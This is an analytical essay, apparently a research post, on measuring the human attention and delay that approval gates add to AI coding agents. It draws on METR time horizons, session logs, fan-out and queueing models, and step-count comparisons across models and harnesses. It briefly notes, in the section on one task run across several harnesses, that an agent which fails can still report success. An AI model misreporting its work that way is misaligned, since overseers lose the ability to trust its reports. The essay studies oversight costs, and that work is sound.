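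METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members had estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another had estimated eight from the finished code changes and the related issue reports. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, but were occasionally further off. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. For comparison, Anthropic had reported correlations of 0.67 for people and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when estimating the length of software tasks from tickets.

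The correlation shows that the judge was good at distinguishing long tasks from short ones, but even a judge whose estimates were all twice the correct time would have a perfect correlation. In most of the 34 cases, this judge's estimate was higher than the human one. METR suggests several reasons, including that the judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and that it processed each transcript separately, so it couldn't identify sessions that were retries of earlier ones. The human figures were also estimates, not measured times, so the check can't show which were more accurate.

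Three details of the method would matter for a study of approvals:

- **Failed work counts as zero hours.** The reviewer still had to answer the prompts. If half the runs fail and a study drops them, because it can't plot a length of zero on a logarithmic scale, it would report only half the real cost of each completed task.
- **The judge imagines a different person.** It estimates times for an engineer with full knowledge of the project, while METR's benchmark times come from people new to it. A study that combined the two sources would be mixing two units under the same name.
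- **Some of the work replaced nobody.** In a sample of eight code changes, staff said they wouldn't have made some of them without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. If that held for the invented run, approvals would take up over 9% of the labour actually saved, instead of 5%.

The transcripts don't show how long people spend on approvals, which is the other half of the curve. METR estimated how long people worked with Claude Code by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several agents were running. Ten-minute windows are far too coarse for approval decisions, which often take only seconds. METR notes elsewhere that measuring how time horizons translate into faster research would require records of how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking, perhaps from screen recordings. Those records,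 combined with a judge's estimates of task length, would be enough to fit gated cost against human-equivalent hours.

### How errors in the hours would change a cost curve

Much of the uncertainty in METR's published horizons doesn't affect a cost curve. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in such figures, because adding or removing a few tasks can change a model's result considerably. A cost curve doesn't depend on the model's horizon, since it needs only the length of each task and the minutes spent on its approvals. But errors in the human completion times affect both the horizon and the cost curve.

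The simplest error in the human times is to make all of them too long or too short by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

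A cost curve would behave similarly. If every task time is too long by a factor of 2.3, all points move the same distance on a logarithmic scale, so the exponent *p* stays the same and only *k* changes. An organisation could still learn whether approval costs grow faster than task length. But the error would be serious in a staffing plan. If costs are proportional to length, a true cost of three minutes per hour would appear as 1.3 minutes, or as 6.9 if the times were too short by the same factor.

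Failed attempts raise a similar problem. METR ignores them because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. If every task became longer by those percentages, the attention needed per hour would fall by 22% to 32%, assuming total attention is proportional to task length.

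Random errors do more damage to the shape of the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors scatter the points sideways, which makes the fitted curve flatter than the real one. In an ordinary straight-line fit of log cost against log length, the expected exponent is

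$$p_{\text{fitted}} = p \times \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

Here *V*<sub>true</sub> is the variance of the true lengths and *V*<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the errors, both on a natural log scale. The formula assumes the errors are unrelated to the true lengths and to the cost. METR's model of the noise gives an error variance of about 0.61 for one timed attempt, 0.15 for the average of four attempts and 1.1 for an expert's estimate.

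Suppose the true exponent is 1.58 and a study uses tasks spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one hour and 32 hours. The variance of their log lengths is then about 1. With one timed attempt per task, the estimated exponent would be about 0.98, so approval cost would look proportional to task length when it actually grows much faster. With expert estimates of task length, the exponent would be 0.75, and approval cost would seem to grow more slowly than task length. With four successful attempts per task, it would be 1.37, which is still too low but correctly shows cost growing faster than task length.

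A wider range of tasks also helps. The task lengths in METR's benchmark differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. Over such a range, the fitted exponent would be about 1.45 even with one attempt per task. METR gives the same reason for trusting its doubling time despite the noise. A study of approvals probably couldn't use such a wide range, because a task that takes a person a few seconds would rarely trigger more than one gate.

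Errors that depend on task length are harder to deal with. Suppose attention cost is proportional to length, and a study times one-hour tasks correctly but records 16-hour tasks as eight hours. Cost then rises 16-fold while measured length rises eightfold, which gives an exponent of 1.33 instead of 1. The opposite mistake, recording eight-hour tasks as 16 hours, gives 0.75. More timed attempts wouldn't remove either error if the same bias affected all of them.

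Both kinds of bias are plausible in METR's data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR and considers it the one bias that could change the doubling time. But METR expects that it overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Few of these estimates can be checked against timed work, since METR acknowledged that most of the longer tasks in its original suite had no human baseline. The two biases would push the exponent in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

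Even perfectly measured hours might not give a smooth curve. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and compared this with how long the task took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. If failures and retries cause many of the gates, the attention needed for approvals could stay almost flat over that range and then start to climb. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the steady relationship continues for longer tasks than they studied, so a curve fitted to tasks of up to 30 hours could be wrong for the week-long tasks that agents now complete.

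## The case for wall-clock time, and what waiting adds

A person might answer an approval request after five seconds or after a weekend. The agent takes the same steps either way, and the task has the same length in human-equivalent hours, so only wall-clock time shows the difference. People waiting for the result and employers with deadlines notice a two-day delay, though they may never learn how many tool calls the agent made.

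Runtime approval is the only category of control surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that pauses an agent while a person decides. It is also one of the two categories that industry uses most.

How much the delay matters depends on the job. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams most often set their maximum response time in minutes, and 17% had set no limit. Of 20 deployments it examined in detail, only five needed answers in real time, and some others processed requests hourly or overnight. An extra half hour hardly matters when the alternative is days of human work. But teams that build voice agents called latency their top challenge, because people expect replies at conversational speed.

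### Active runtime and elapsed time

Elapsed time measures how long the user waits for the result. But unlike active runtime, it includes the approval delays that the cost curve is supposed to explain.

Suppose ten runs each have 30 minutes of active runtime, and their delays range from zero to 90 minutes because some reviewers were away from their desks. On a chart of delay against elapsed time, all ten points lie on a straight line, and each extra minute of length seems to bring an extra minute of delay. Yet the tasks were equally long. More generally, if delay has nothing to do with active runtime, a straight-line fit of delay against elapsed time still has an expected slope of

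$$\text{slope} = \frac{V_{\text{delay}}}{V_{\text{active}} + V_{\text{delay}}}$$

where each *V* is the variance of that part of the elapsed time. If delays vary ten times as much as active runtimes, the slope is 0.91. Against active runtime, it would be zero.

In real sessions, most of the time is spent waiting for people. *TraceLab* (2026) collected logs from 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, the average session lasted 7.5 hours from first event to last, but the model generated text for only 14 minutes of that and tools ran for 23 minutes. Gaps before a user's next message made up 91.6% of all session time, and still made up 64.3% when each gap was capped at one hour.

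Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, which analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. In sessions with more than one user message, the median share of time spent waiting for the user was 80.1%. A chart that measures task length by elapsed time would therefore mostly show how long users took to respond.

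Active runtime avoids this problem only if the log leaves out approval waits, and some logs don't. Codex reports how long each command ran, but for Claude Code, *TraceLab* had to calculate tool time from the call to the result. If a permission prompt appeared in between, the wait would count as tool time, and so as active runtime. A study that used these figures uncorrected would count some of the approval delay as task length.

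### How long people take to answer

The Codex logs come closest to measuring approval waits during ordinary work. For each tool call, they give both the time from the model's request to the recorded result and the time the command itself ran. The difference includes any wait for approval, but also the time taken to start the shell and schedule the command, so SyFI TraceLab treats it as an upper limit on the approval wait.

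Across 338,000 calls, the median difference was 0.16 seconds, the 90th percentile was 0.31 seconds and the 99th was 10.2 seconds. Nobody can read and answer a prompt in 0.31 seconds, so at least 90% of the calls must have run without a person's approval. The differences total about 130 hours, so the slowest 1% of calls waited at most 2.3 minutes on average. The invented run's 90 seconds per gate is below that limit, but the logs can't show which of the slow calls were waiting for a person.

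People take much longer to send their next message after the agent has finished. SyFI TraceLab reports a median gap of 86 seconds, a 90th percentile of about 15 minutes and a 99th percentile of 11.2 hours. The mean is 39.5 minutes, and gaps longer than an hour account for about 90% of the idle time.

These gaps aren't approval waits. The user may be reading the finished work, deciding what to do next or sleeping. But approvals are also delayed when the user is away, so approval waits could have a similar long tail. If each of the 24 gates in the invented run had a wait equal to the median gap of 86 seconds, the waits would total 34 minutes. With the mean gap, they would total nearly 16 hours.

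Longer runs would also be more likely to include an extreme wait. If each gate independently had a 1% chance of waiting over 11.2 hours, the chance of at least one such wait would be 21% for a run with 24 gates and 52% for a run with 72. A study of a few dozen runs could easily get a different growth pattern if one or two prompts appeared just before somebody went home. Capping each wait at an hour, as SyFI TraceLab does in one of its tables, would make the results steadier, but it would leave out the delays that users mind most.

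Response times can also help show whether reviewers are really reviewing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency, along with how often reviewers edit or reject requests, as evidence that human approval is more than a formality. A single latency figure isn't enough, because a request that waits an hour while the reviewer is at lunch has a latency of an hour even if the reviewer then approves it within one second. A log would need to record when the request appeared, when the reviewer opened it and when they answered.

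### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers studied machines that stop and wait for people long before coding agents existed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that travels in whatever direction its user sets until it hits a tree or a rock, then waits for new instructions. Its neglect time, *NT*, is how long it keeps making acceptable progress without attention. Its interaction time, *IT*, is how long the user needs to get it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", since much of the work is mental and hard to time.)

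These two times determine what share of the user's attention one robot takes up, and how many robots the user could run at once, which is called fan-out:

$$\text{attention demand} = \frac{IT}{IT + NT} \qquad\qquad \text{fan-out} = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

An agent with approval gates fits this model well. In the invented run, the neglect time is the 75 seconds of work between gates, and the interaction time is the 30 seconds of review. One such agent takes 29% of the reviewer's attention, which gives a fan-out of 3.5. If the prompts arrived at perfectly regular intervals, the reviewer could handle three agents without making any wait, but not four.

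Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first left simulated robots alone and recorded how long they made progress, but users left the robots unattended for much less time than that. They redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it a nearer goal when they didn't trust it with a distant one. Olsen and Wood got better results by measuring how long robots were active between commands during real use. The same problem could affect measurements of agents, since many people watch them work instead of waiting for a prompt.

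Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the user has to check which robot needs help and remember what it was doing before solving its problem and giving a command. If switching between agents added 15 seconds to each review in the invented run, fan-out would fall from 3.5 to 2.7.

### What happens when agents have to queue

The basic formula assumes that the user attends to each machine as soon as it stops. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time, *WT*, for drones that need help but don't get it immediately:

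$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one or has not noticed that it needs help. The 60-second wait in the invented run reduces fan-out to 75 / (30 + 60) + 1, or about 1.8, roughly half the earlier figure.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them in the military or in officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones on two 30-minute missions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a drone. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed they were waiting. On the busier mission, these unnoticed waits made up 72% of the time drones spent waiting or being dealt with.

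On that mission, including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's software. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The version that showed upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes did badly, because operators became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

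An approval prompt is easier to notice than a drone drifting off course, because the agent stops and the software can send an alert. Coding agents should therefore spend less time than drones waiting for someone to notice that they need attention, at least when the reviewer is at the computer.

The formula with waiting time also suits drones better than software. It counts a minute of waiting as a minute of the operator's capacity, which is reasonable if a waiting drone might fly into danger. But a coding agent that stops at a gate usually does nothing while it waits. If the reviewer spends the 60 seconds on another agent's request, that time isn't lost, and the limit of 1.8 agents is too low.

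A standard queueing model can separate the reviewer's work from the agents' waiting. The table shows the results of such a model for several copies of the invented run. The model assumes that the reviewer is always available, so agents wait only when another request is ahead of theirs, and that working and reading times are exponentially distributed, with means of 75 and 30 seconds.

| Agents running | Reviewer busy | Average wait in queue | Delay per run | Attention per run | Runs finished per hour |
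|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0 s | 12 min | 12 min | 1.4 |
| 2 | 53% | 9 s | 15 min | 12 min | 2.6 |
| 3 | 72% | 20 s | 20 min | 12 min | 3.6 |
| 4 | 85% | 36 s | 26 min | 12 min | 4.3 |

Queues form well before the fan-out limit of 3.5 agents, because prompts arrive irregularly and two agents sometimes stop at about the same time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The reviewer in the table exceeds 70% with three agents.

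The table also shows why someone reviewing several agents in parallel may not notice the delay. With four agents instead of one, the delay in each run more than doubles, but the reviewer finishes three times as many runs per hour and is never idle while an agent waits. Someone who needs one particular result does notice the delay, because that result takes 56 minutes instead of 42.

METR measured how many agents its staff ran in parallel, using the same Claude Code transcripts from which it had estimated task lengths. One of the seven staff members averaged 2.32 main agents when at least one was active, or 2.74 including subagents. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents, so they usually had only one running.

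The heaviest user often had ten or more terminal windows open, and wrote detailed plans so that agents could sometimes work alone for one to three hours or more. This person's estimated time savings were also the highest, at nearly 12 times, compared with two to six times for the others. METR doesn't claim that running agents in parallel caused the difference, and notes that the extra tasks may have been less valuable. The figures show that fan-out in practice can be well below the number of sessions a person has open.

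### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured the length of a turn in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

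The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. It suggests that experienced users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

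From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of sessions. People may also have moved from hobby projects over the holidays to more limited tasks at work. Either change could have shortened the longest turns even if a given task took as long as before.

Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, and it is an imperfect measure of task length for similar reasons. Turns can get shorter because a better model finishes the same work sooner or because subagents do several parts of it at once, and they get longer when tasks are more ambitious. A median that stays at 45 seconds could therefore mean that nothing has changed, or that agents do twice as much in the same time. The data also come mainly from programming.

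It's unclear how approval waits affect these figures. Anthropic describes the durations as elapsed time and doesn't mention permission prompts in its definition of a turn. If a turn continues while a prompt is on the screen, some of the 45-minute turns could include long waits for a person to respond. In that case, experienced users' shift towards approving everything automatically would have shortened turns, even if agents worked just as long.

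Liu and colleagues found that Copilot's turns are similarly uneven, with a median of 63 seconds and a mean of 6.6 minutes. A few very long turns pull the mean slightly above the 90th percentile. Because long turns are so rare, it is difficult to study long tasks with a random sample of everyday use. At the January peak in Claude Code, a researcher would have needed nearly 100,000 turns to get 100 that lasted more than 45 minutes.

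### A faster agent and the same reviewer

The main weakness of clock time is that it changes with the agent's speed. The first section's table showed this for attention cost, and the same is true of delay. The invented run takes 30 minutes without gates and 66 minutes with them, which is 2.2 times as long. If a faster model cuts active runtime to 15 minutes and the reviewer behaves as before, the run takes 51 minutes with gates, or 3.4 times as long. If active runtime falls to three minutes, the ratio is 13.

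The delay is 36 minutes in every case, but a company that tracked this ratio could conclude that its approval process got worse with every model upgrade.

The ratio is still useful for showing how little a faster agent helps when people are the bottleneck. Halving active runtime delivers the result only 23% sooner. Even an agent that worked instantly would leave the user waiting 36 minutes. Anthropic sells a faster mode for some of its models at at least twice the usual price, and a customer with many approval gates would benefit much less from it than a customer with none.

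Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep going at once, has the same weakness. When active runtime falls to 15 minutes, the agent works for only 37.5 seconds between gates, and fan-out drops from 3.5 to 2.25. But each run still needs 12 minutes of attention, so the reviewer can complete at most five runs an hour with either model. An employer usually cares more about how many jobs get done than about fan-out.

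Olsen and Goodrich identified this problem in robots. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the user can ignore it for longer. Its neglect time increases even though it is no more capable. Similarly, an agent on an overloaded server would seem to need less supervision per hour of runtime.

### Paying for running time but not for waiting

Some companies now charge for agents by the hour. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a rate of $0.08 per session-hour for Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts agents for customers, in addition to the charge for the text the model processes. The hourly charge applies only while the agent is working, not while it waits for a message or for a person to confirm a tool call. Alibaba Cloud similarly charges 0.5 yuan per hour for running sessions.

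At Anthropic's rate, the hypothetical run would cost four cents in running time, and the 36 minutes of delay would add nothing. The reviewer's 12 minutes would cost $12 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. The hourly charge therefore gives customers almost no reason to answer prompts quickly, so any pressure to do so has to come from the people who need the result. But the meter is useful for research because it records active runtime to the millisecond and excludes approval waits.

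Waiting can still raise the cost indirectly, by letting cached text expire. A model has to process the session's history before each new step, and providers cache the processed text so that reusing it costs less. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes. In the Copilot data, the median reusable share of text was at least 95% after pauses of under two minutes between turns, but close to zero after pauses of more than ten minutes.

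The median Copilot model call had about 68,000 tokens of input (the short pieces of text that models process). For Claude Opus 5.5, reading that much from the cache costs about one cent, and storing it again after the cache expires costs 34 cents. A single approval that takes longer than five minutes could add about 33 cents, eight times the charge for the whole run's active time. If all 24 approvals took that long, they would add about $8.

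## Does a task keep its length when the model or harness changes?

A company that tracks its approval costs for a year will probably change models several times, and perhaps the harness too. If reviewers then spend more time per step or per hour of task length, either the reviewing has become harder or the same work now counts as fewer steps or hours. Telling these apart requires giving different agents the same task and checking which measures of its length stay the same.

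### One task, six calls or 108

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, where they ran one task with five models and seven harnesses. The agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, patch a file, commit the change, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. The researchers then inspected the repository, because an agent that fails can still report success.

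The table shows how many tool calls three of the models made with ordinary command-line programs. Every run in it completed the task.

| Harness | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Tau | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| opencode | 11 | 21 | 17 |
| Codex | 20 | 14 | 6 |

GLM-5.2 made more than three times as many calls as Terra under Codex, but fewer than Terra under opencode. The rate for converting one model's steps into another's therefore depends on the harness.

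The longest run that completed the task took 108 calls. It used Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, in the Codex harness with a catalogue of 44 GitHub tools. The same model and harness took 16 calls with command-line programs instead of the catalogue.

Some of this variation is chance, since most of these combinations ran only once. When the researchers repeated identical runs, the largest typically processed 1.5 times as much text as the smallest, and in one case 5.4 times as much. A difference between 11 and 14 calls is therefore weak evidence that two combinations differ. Chance is also a problem for using step counts to measure a task's length, because the same agent can take a different number of steps each time it runs the task.

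The number of consequential actions should vary much less. The task requires three changes to the repository: a branch, a commit and a pull request. If only those needed approval, a reviewer would get about three requests whether the agent made six calls or 108, as long as it didn't repeat any of the changes or combine several in one command.

### What counts as one step

Step counts also differ because researchers define steps differently. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 administrative tasks in simulated hospital and insurance systems, such as asking an insurer to authorise a treatment. It counted a step each time the model received input and chose what to do, however many actions the model then took. GPT-5.4 used relatively few steps because it often put several actions in one turn, such as a click followed by typing.

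Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest steps of all because it tended to give up when it struggled, while other models kept trying until they reached the step limit. It completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with 36% for the best agent. A low step count can therefore result from efficient work, a definition that fits more work into each step, or an agent that gave up.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, changed only the tools. They gave Codex and Claude Code 100 tasks that required changes to existing software. In one condition, the agents had their usual tools for running commands and editing files. In another, they had a single tool that ran whatever code they wrote. The success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but the number of tool calls changed:

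| Agent | Usual tools | Single code tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 22.9 calls per run | 17.1 calls per run | −25% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.9 calls per run | 30.1 calls per run | +8% |

Codex often combined several lookups in one script. Claude Code didn't, and it also had to write a script for every edit that its normal editing tool would have handled. So the same restriction made the tasks look shorter with Codex and longer with Claude Code.

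The result for Codex also depends on what counts as a step. Its tasks became a quarter shorter when measured in tool calls, but the number of model calls hardly changed, going from 18.2 to 18.0 per run.

The experiment bypassed all permission prompts, so it doesn't show how bundling would affect review time. If the 120 calls in the invented run were bundled into 30 scripts and the reviewer had the same content to read, review would still take 12 minutes. Review time per step would rise from 6 seconds to 24, while review time per human-equivalent hour would stay at three minutes.

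In the earlier formula, *A* = *s* × *g* × *m*, the number of steps *s* has fallen to a quarter of what it was. If the 24 actions that need approval are in 24 different scripts, the gated share *g* rises from 20% to 80%, which cancels out the drop in steps. A team that still budgeted 6 seconds per step would set aside 3 minutes for a run that needs 12.

A narrower definition of a step can remove some of these differences. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents explore artificial worlds to discover their hidden rules. They counted only interactions with the world as steps, and left out checking the current state, taking notes and running Python code. In one world, every model had 50 steps to work out how a chain of five rules transformed sequences of letters, but the average number of tool calls ranged from 54 for GLM-4.5 to 99 for Qwen3-235B.

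In that test the researchers set the number of steps, so the models had to match. The differences were much larger when models could decide when to stop. In a simulated genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 made 12 tool calls on average and GLM-4.5 made 133. When DeepSeek-V3 was required to use 25 steps, it made 71 tool calls and scored slightly worse than with 12. In open-ended work like this, the length of a run depends heavily on when the agent decides it has enough information.

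### How twenty operations become eighty

Retries can lengthen a task even when an agent gets most operations right. Wang and colleagues give an example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* in which twenty operations become eighty. How much retries lengthen a task depends largely on when the agent notices its mistakes.

Suppose a task needs *n* operations, and each attempt at one succeeds with probability *q*. If the agent checks every operation immediately and repeats it until it works, the expected total is

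$$\frac{n}{q}$$

If the agent checks only at the end and has to start over after any mistake, the expected total is

$$\frac{n}{q^{\,n}}$$

At an accuracy *q* of 93.3%, a task of 20 operations grows to about 21 if each operation is checked immediately, but to 80 if there is a single check at the end. With immediate checks, it would reach 80 only if *q* were as low as 25%.

A better model can therefore shorten the same task. If accuracy rises from 93.3% to 99%, the expected total with a check at the end falls from 80 operations to about 24. A harness that runs tests after every change could reduce the total by a similar amount without a new model. If the share of operations needing approval and the review time per approval stayed the same, approval cost would fall by the same proportion.

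The formulas assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it still has the same wrong belief, and then the task becomes even longer or never finishes.

### Counting the fewest possible actions

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, in which Wang and colleagues introduce the HORIZON benchmark, defines a task's required length as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so retries don't change it. Their example of shopping for headphones requires eight actions, starting with a search, a price filter and a sort by rating, and ending with checkout. If a real agent takes 24 actions, the required length is still eight, and the extra 16 count as inefficiency.

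Even this small example involves choices. The instruction sets only a price limit, so sorting by rating is unnecessary and a strict minimum might be seven. If the shop's search box accepts a price limit, filtering is unnecessary too. An agent that can order through a single script might need only one tool call. The minimum depends on which actions are available, not on the agent's skill, so a study would have to use one list of actions for every agent, even those that bundle their calls.

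Wang and colleagues suggest three ways to find the minimum number of actions a task needs: expert demonstrations, programs that solve the task perfectly, and formal specifications. The last two work for tasks with known rules, such as the Towers of Hanoi, where a formula gives the exact number of moves. A demonstration shows only that a certain number of actions is enough, because the expert may have missed a shorter route.

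Minimum length is harder to define for open-ended work. Suppose a program crashes because of one wrong character. An agent that already knew where the character was would need only one edit, so the minimum would exclude even a day spent finding it. A fairer minimum would assume that the agent starts without this knowledge and searches as efficiently as possible, but nobody can calculate that for a large codebase. Research has the same problem, because most of the work is finding out what to do.

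Wang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by building longer tasks from shorter ones. They insert steps that even an ideal agent can't skip, such as one or two permission checks in an operating-system task, or they combine several tasks into one. This guarantees that each version is longer than the last. But the exponent *p* in *C* = *kL<sup>p</sup>* depends on how many times longer one task is than another, so fitting a growth curve requires actual counts as well as the right order.

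A more practical choice is to count the actions in a good solution without claiming it is the shortest. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) did this for 120 tasks in six families and tested eight models on them. Average success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest to the longest task in a family, so the counts are related to difficulty, although longer tasks may also be harder for other reasons. The study rescaled the counts within each family from zero for the shortest task to one for the longest, so its lengths are comparable only within a family.

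Unlike a log of the agent's actions, a reference solution lets a team estimate the number of approval gates before any agent has run, by marking which of the solution's actions would need approval. Any gates beyond that number would show how much extra reviewing the agent's detours cause.

### The same model at two speeds

Wall-clock time can change even if the agent takes the same steps. METR doesn't publish how long agents take on its tasks, because the time varies greatly with the company that hosts the model and the agent's exact setup.

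The fast mode that Anthropic sells, for example, runs the same model with the same capabilities but produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. It does little to shorten the wait before the first token. New versions of a model can also be faster at the normal setting. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the new models generate tokens up to 30% faster than the previous versions.

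Fast mode speeds up text generation but not tools, so it would shorten only part of the invented run's 30 minutes of active runtime. With the average *TraceLab* session's split of 14 minutes of model time to 23 of tool time, the run would take about 23 minutes in fast mode, and attention per minute of runtime would rise from 24 seconds to 31. The effect would be larger if the 30 minutes were all spent generating text, in which case the run would take 12 minutes and attention would rise to 60 seconds per minute.

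That also means no single correction can convert normal runtimes into fast ones. A run that mostly writes code would become much shorter, while one that mostly waits for tests would hardly change. A study could record tool time and model time separately, but tool time would still depend on the computer that runs the tests.

The harness affects runtime too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. One of them, mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds, so agents spent some of their runtime waiting for jobs they had moved to the background. Token use per solved task also changed for some models. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens under mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million under another harness, Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number under all three.

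These differences were only weakly related to whether the agents succeeded. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. A harness can therefore change a task's measured length in tokens or minutes without making the task much harder or easier to complete.

### The same hour for every model

Human-equivalent hours pass this test by definition, whether the agent bundles its calls, retries everything or runs in fast mode.

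This stability can also hide failures. An agent that gives up after five steps may trigger only one gate, so its reviewer spends 30 seconds on a four-hour task. The rate would be 7.5 seconds per human-equivalent hour, compared with three minutes for the agent that finished the task. Any comparison in human-equivalent hours therefore has to include whether each agent completed the task.

An hour of human work is also harder for models in some domains than in others. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), leading models had 50% time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software and reasoning, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen. METR gives poor perception as one reason. Individual benchmarks were noisy, and the exact ratios have probably changed since mid-2025.

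Newer results suggest that the gap remained in 2026. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the computer-use tasks that people were expected to finish in under 45 minutes, and none of those expected to take between 163 minutes and six hours. On METR's mainly software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. The two benchmarks used different models and different rules for success, so their results can't be used to calculate a new ratio. Both models now have stronger successors.

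Differences like these could affect approval time through retries. Suppose a coding task and a form-filling task would each take a skilled person an hour. An agent finishes the coding on its first attempt and triggers six gates, the same rate as in the invented run. It needs three attempts at the forms, with six gates each time. At 30 seconds per gate, the reviewer spends three minutes on the coding and nine on the forms. A curve fitted only to coding tasks would badly underestimate the approval time for the forms.

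### When a longer task is hardly any harder

Even within METR's own tasks, equal increases in human time don't always bring equal increases in difficulty, as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes shows. They measured it with two statistical models, one of which is:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - b\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *a* is the AI model's ability, and *b* is a constant that all models share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. The standard approach assumes that *f* is a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

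On the resulting curve, increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The researchers checked the curve by predicting results for groups of related tasks left out of the fitting. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

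Suppose a three-minute task and a 30-minute task are equally difficult for an agent, and retries add two gates to each. That is 40 extra gates per human-equivalent hour for the short task and four for the long one. The flat stretch should matter less for today's leading models, which rarely fail tasks this short.

Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that later work found a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR also reports that in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, the price paid for a programming job did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR would have expected price to be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours and says it doesn't know why there was no correlation.

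The table shows how each change affects the measured length of one task if everything else stays the same.

| Change | Agent steps | Fewest possible actions | Active runtime | Human-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model runs faster | Same | Same | Shorter | Same |
| The agent puts several actions in one script | Fewer | Same, if the list of actions is fixed | Same or shorter | Same |
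| The agent needs more retries | More | Same | Longer | Same |
| The agent gives up early | Fewer | Same | Shorter | Same |
| A new harness offers different tools | More or fewer | May change, unless the list of actions is fixed | Longer or shorter | Same |
| Researchers time people who already know the project | Same | Same | Same | Fewer |

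## What drives the reviewer's effort: the number of requests, the amount of work or the time that passes?

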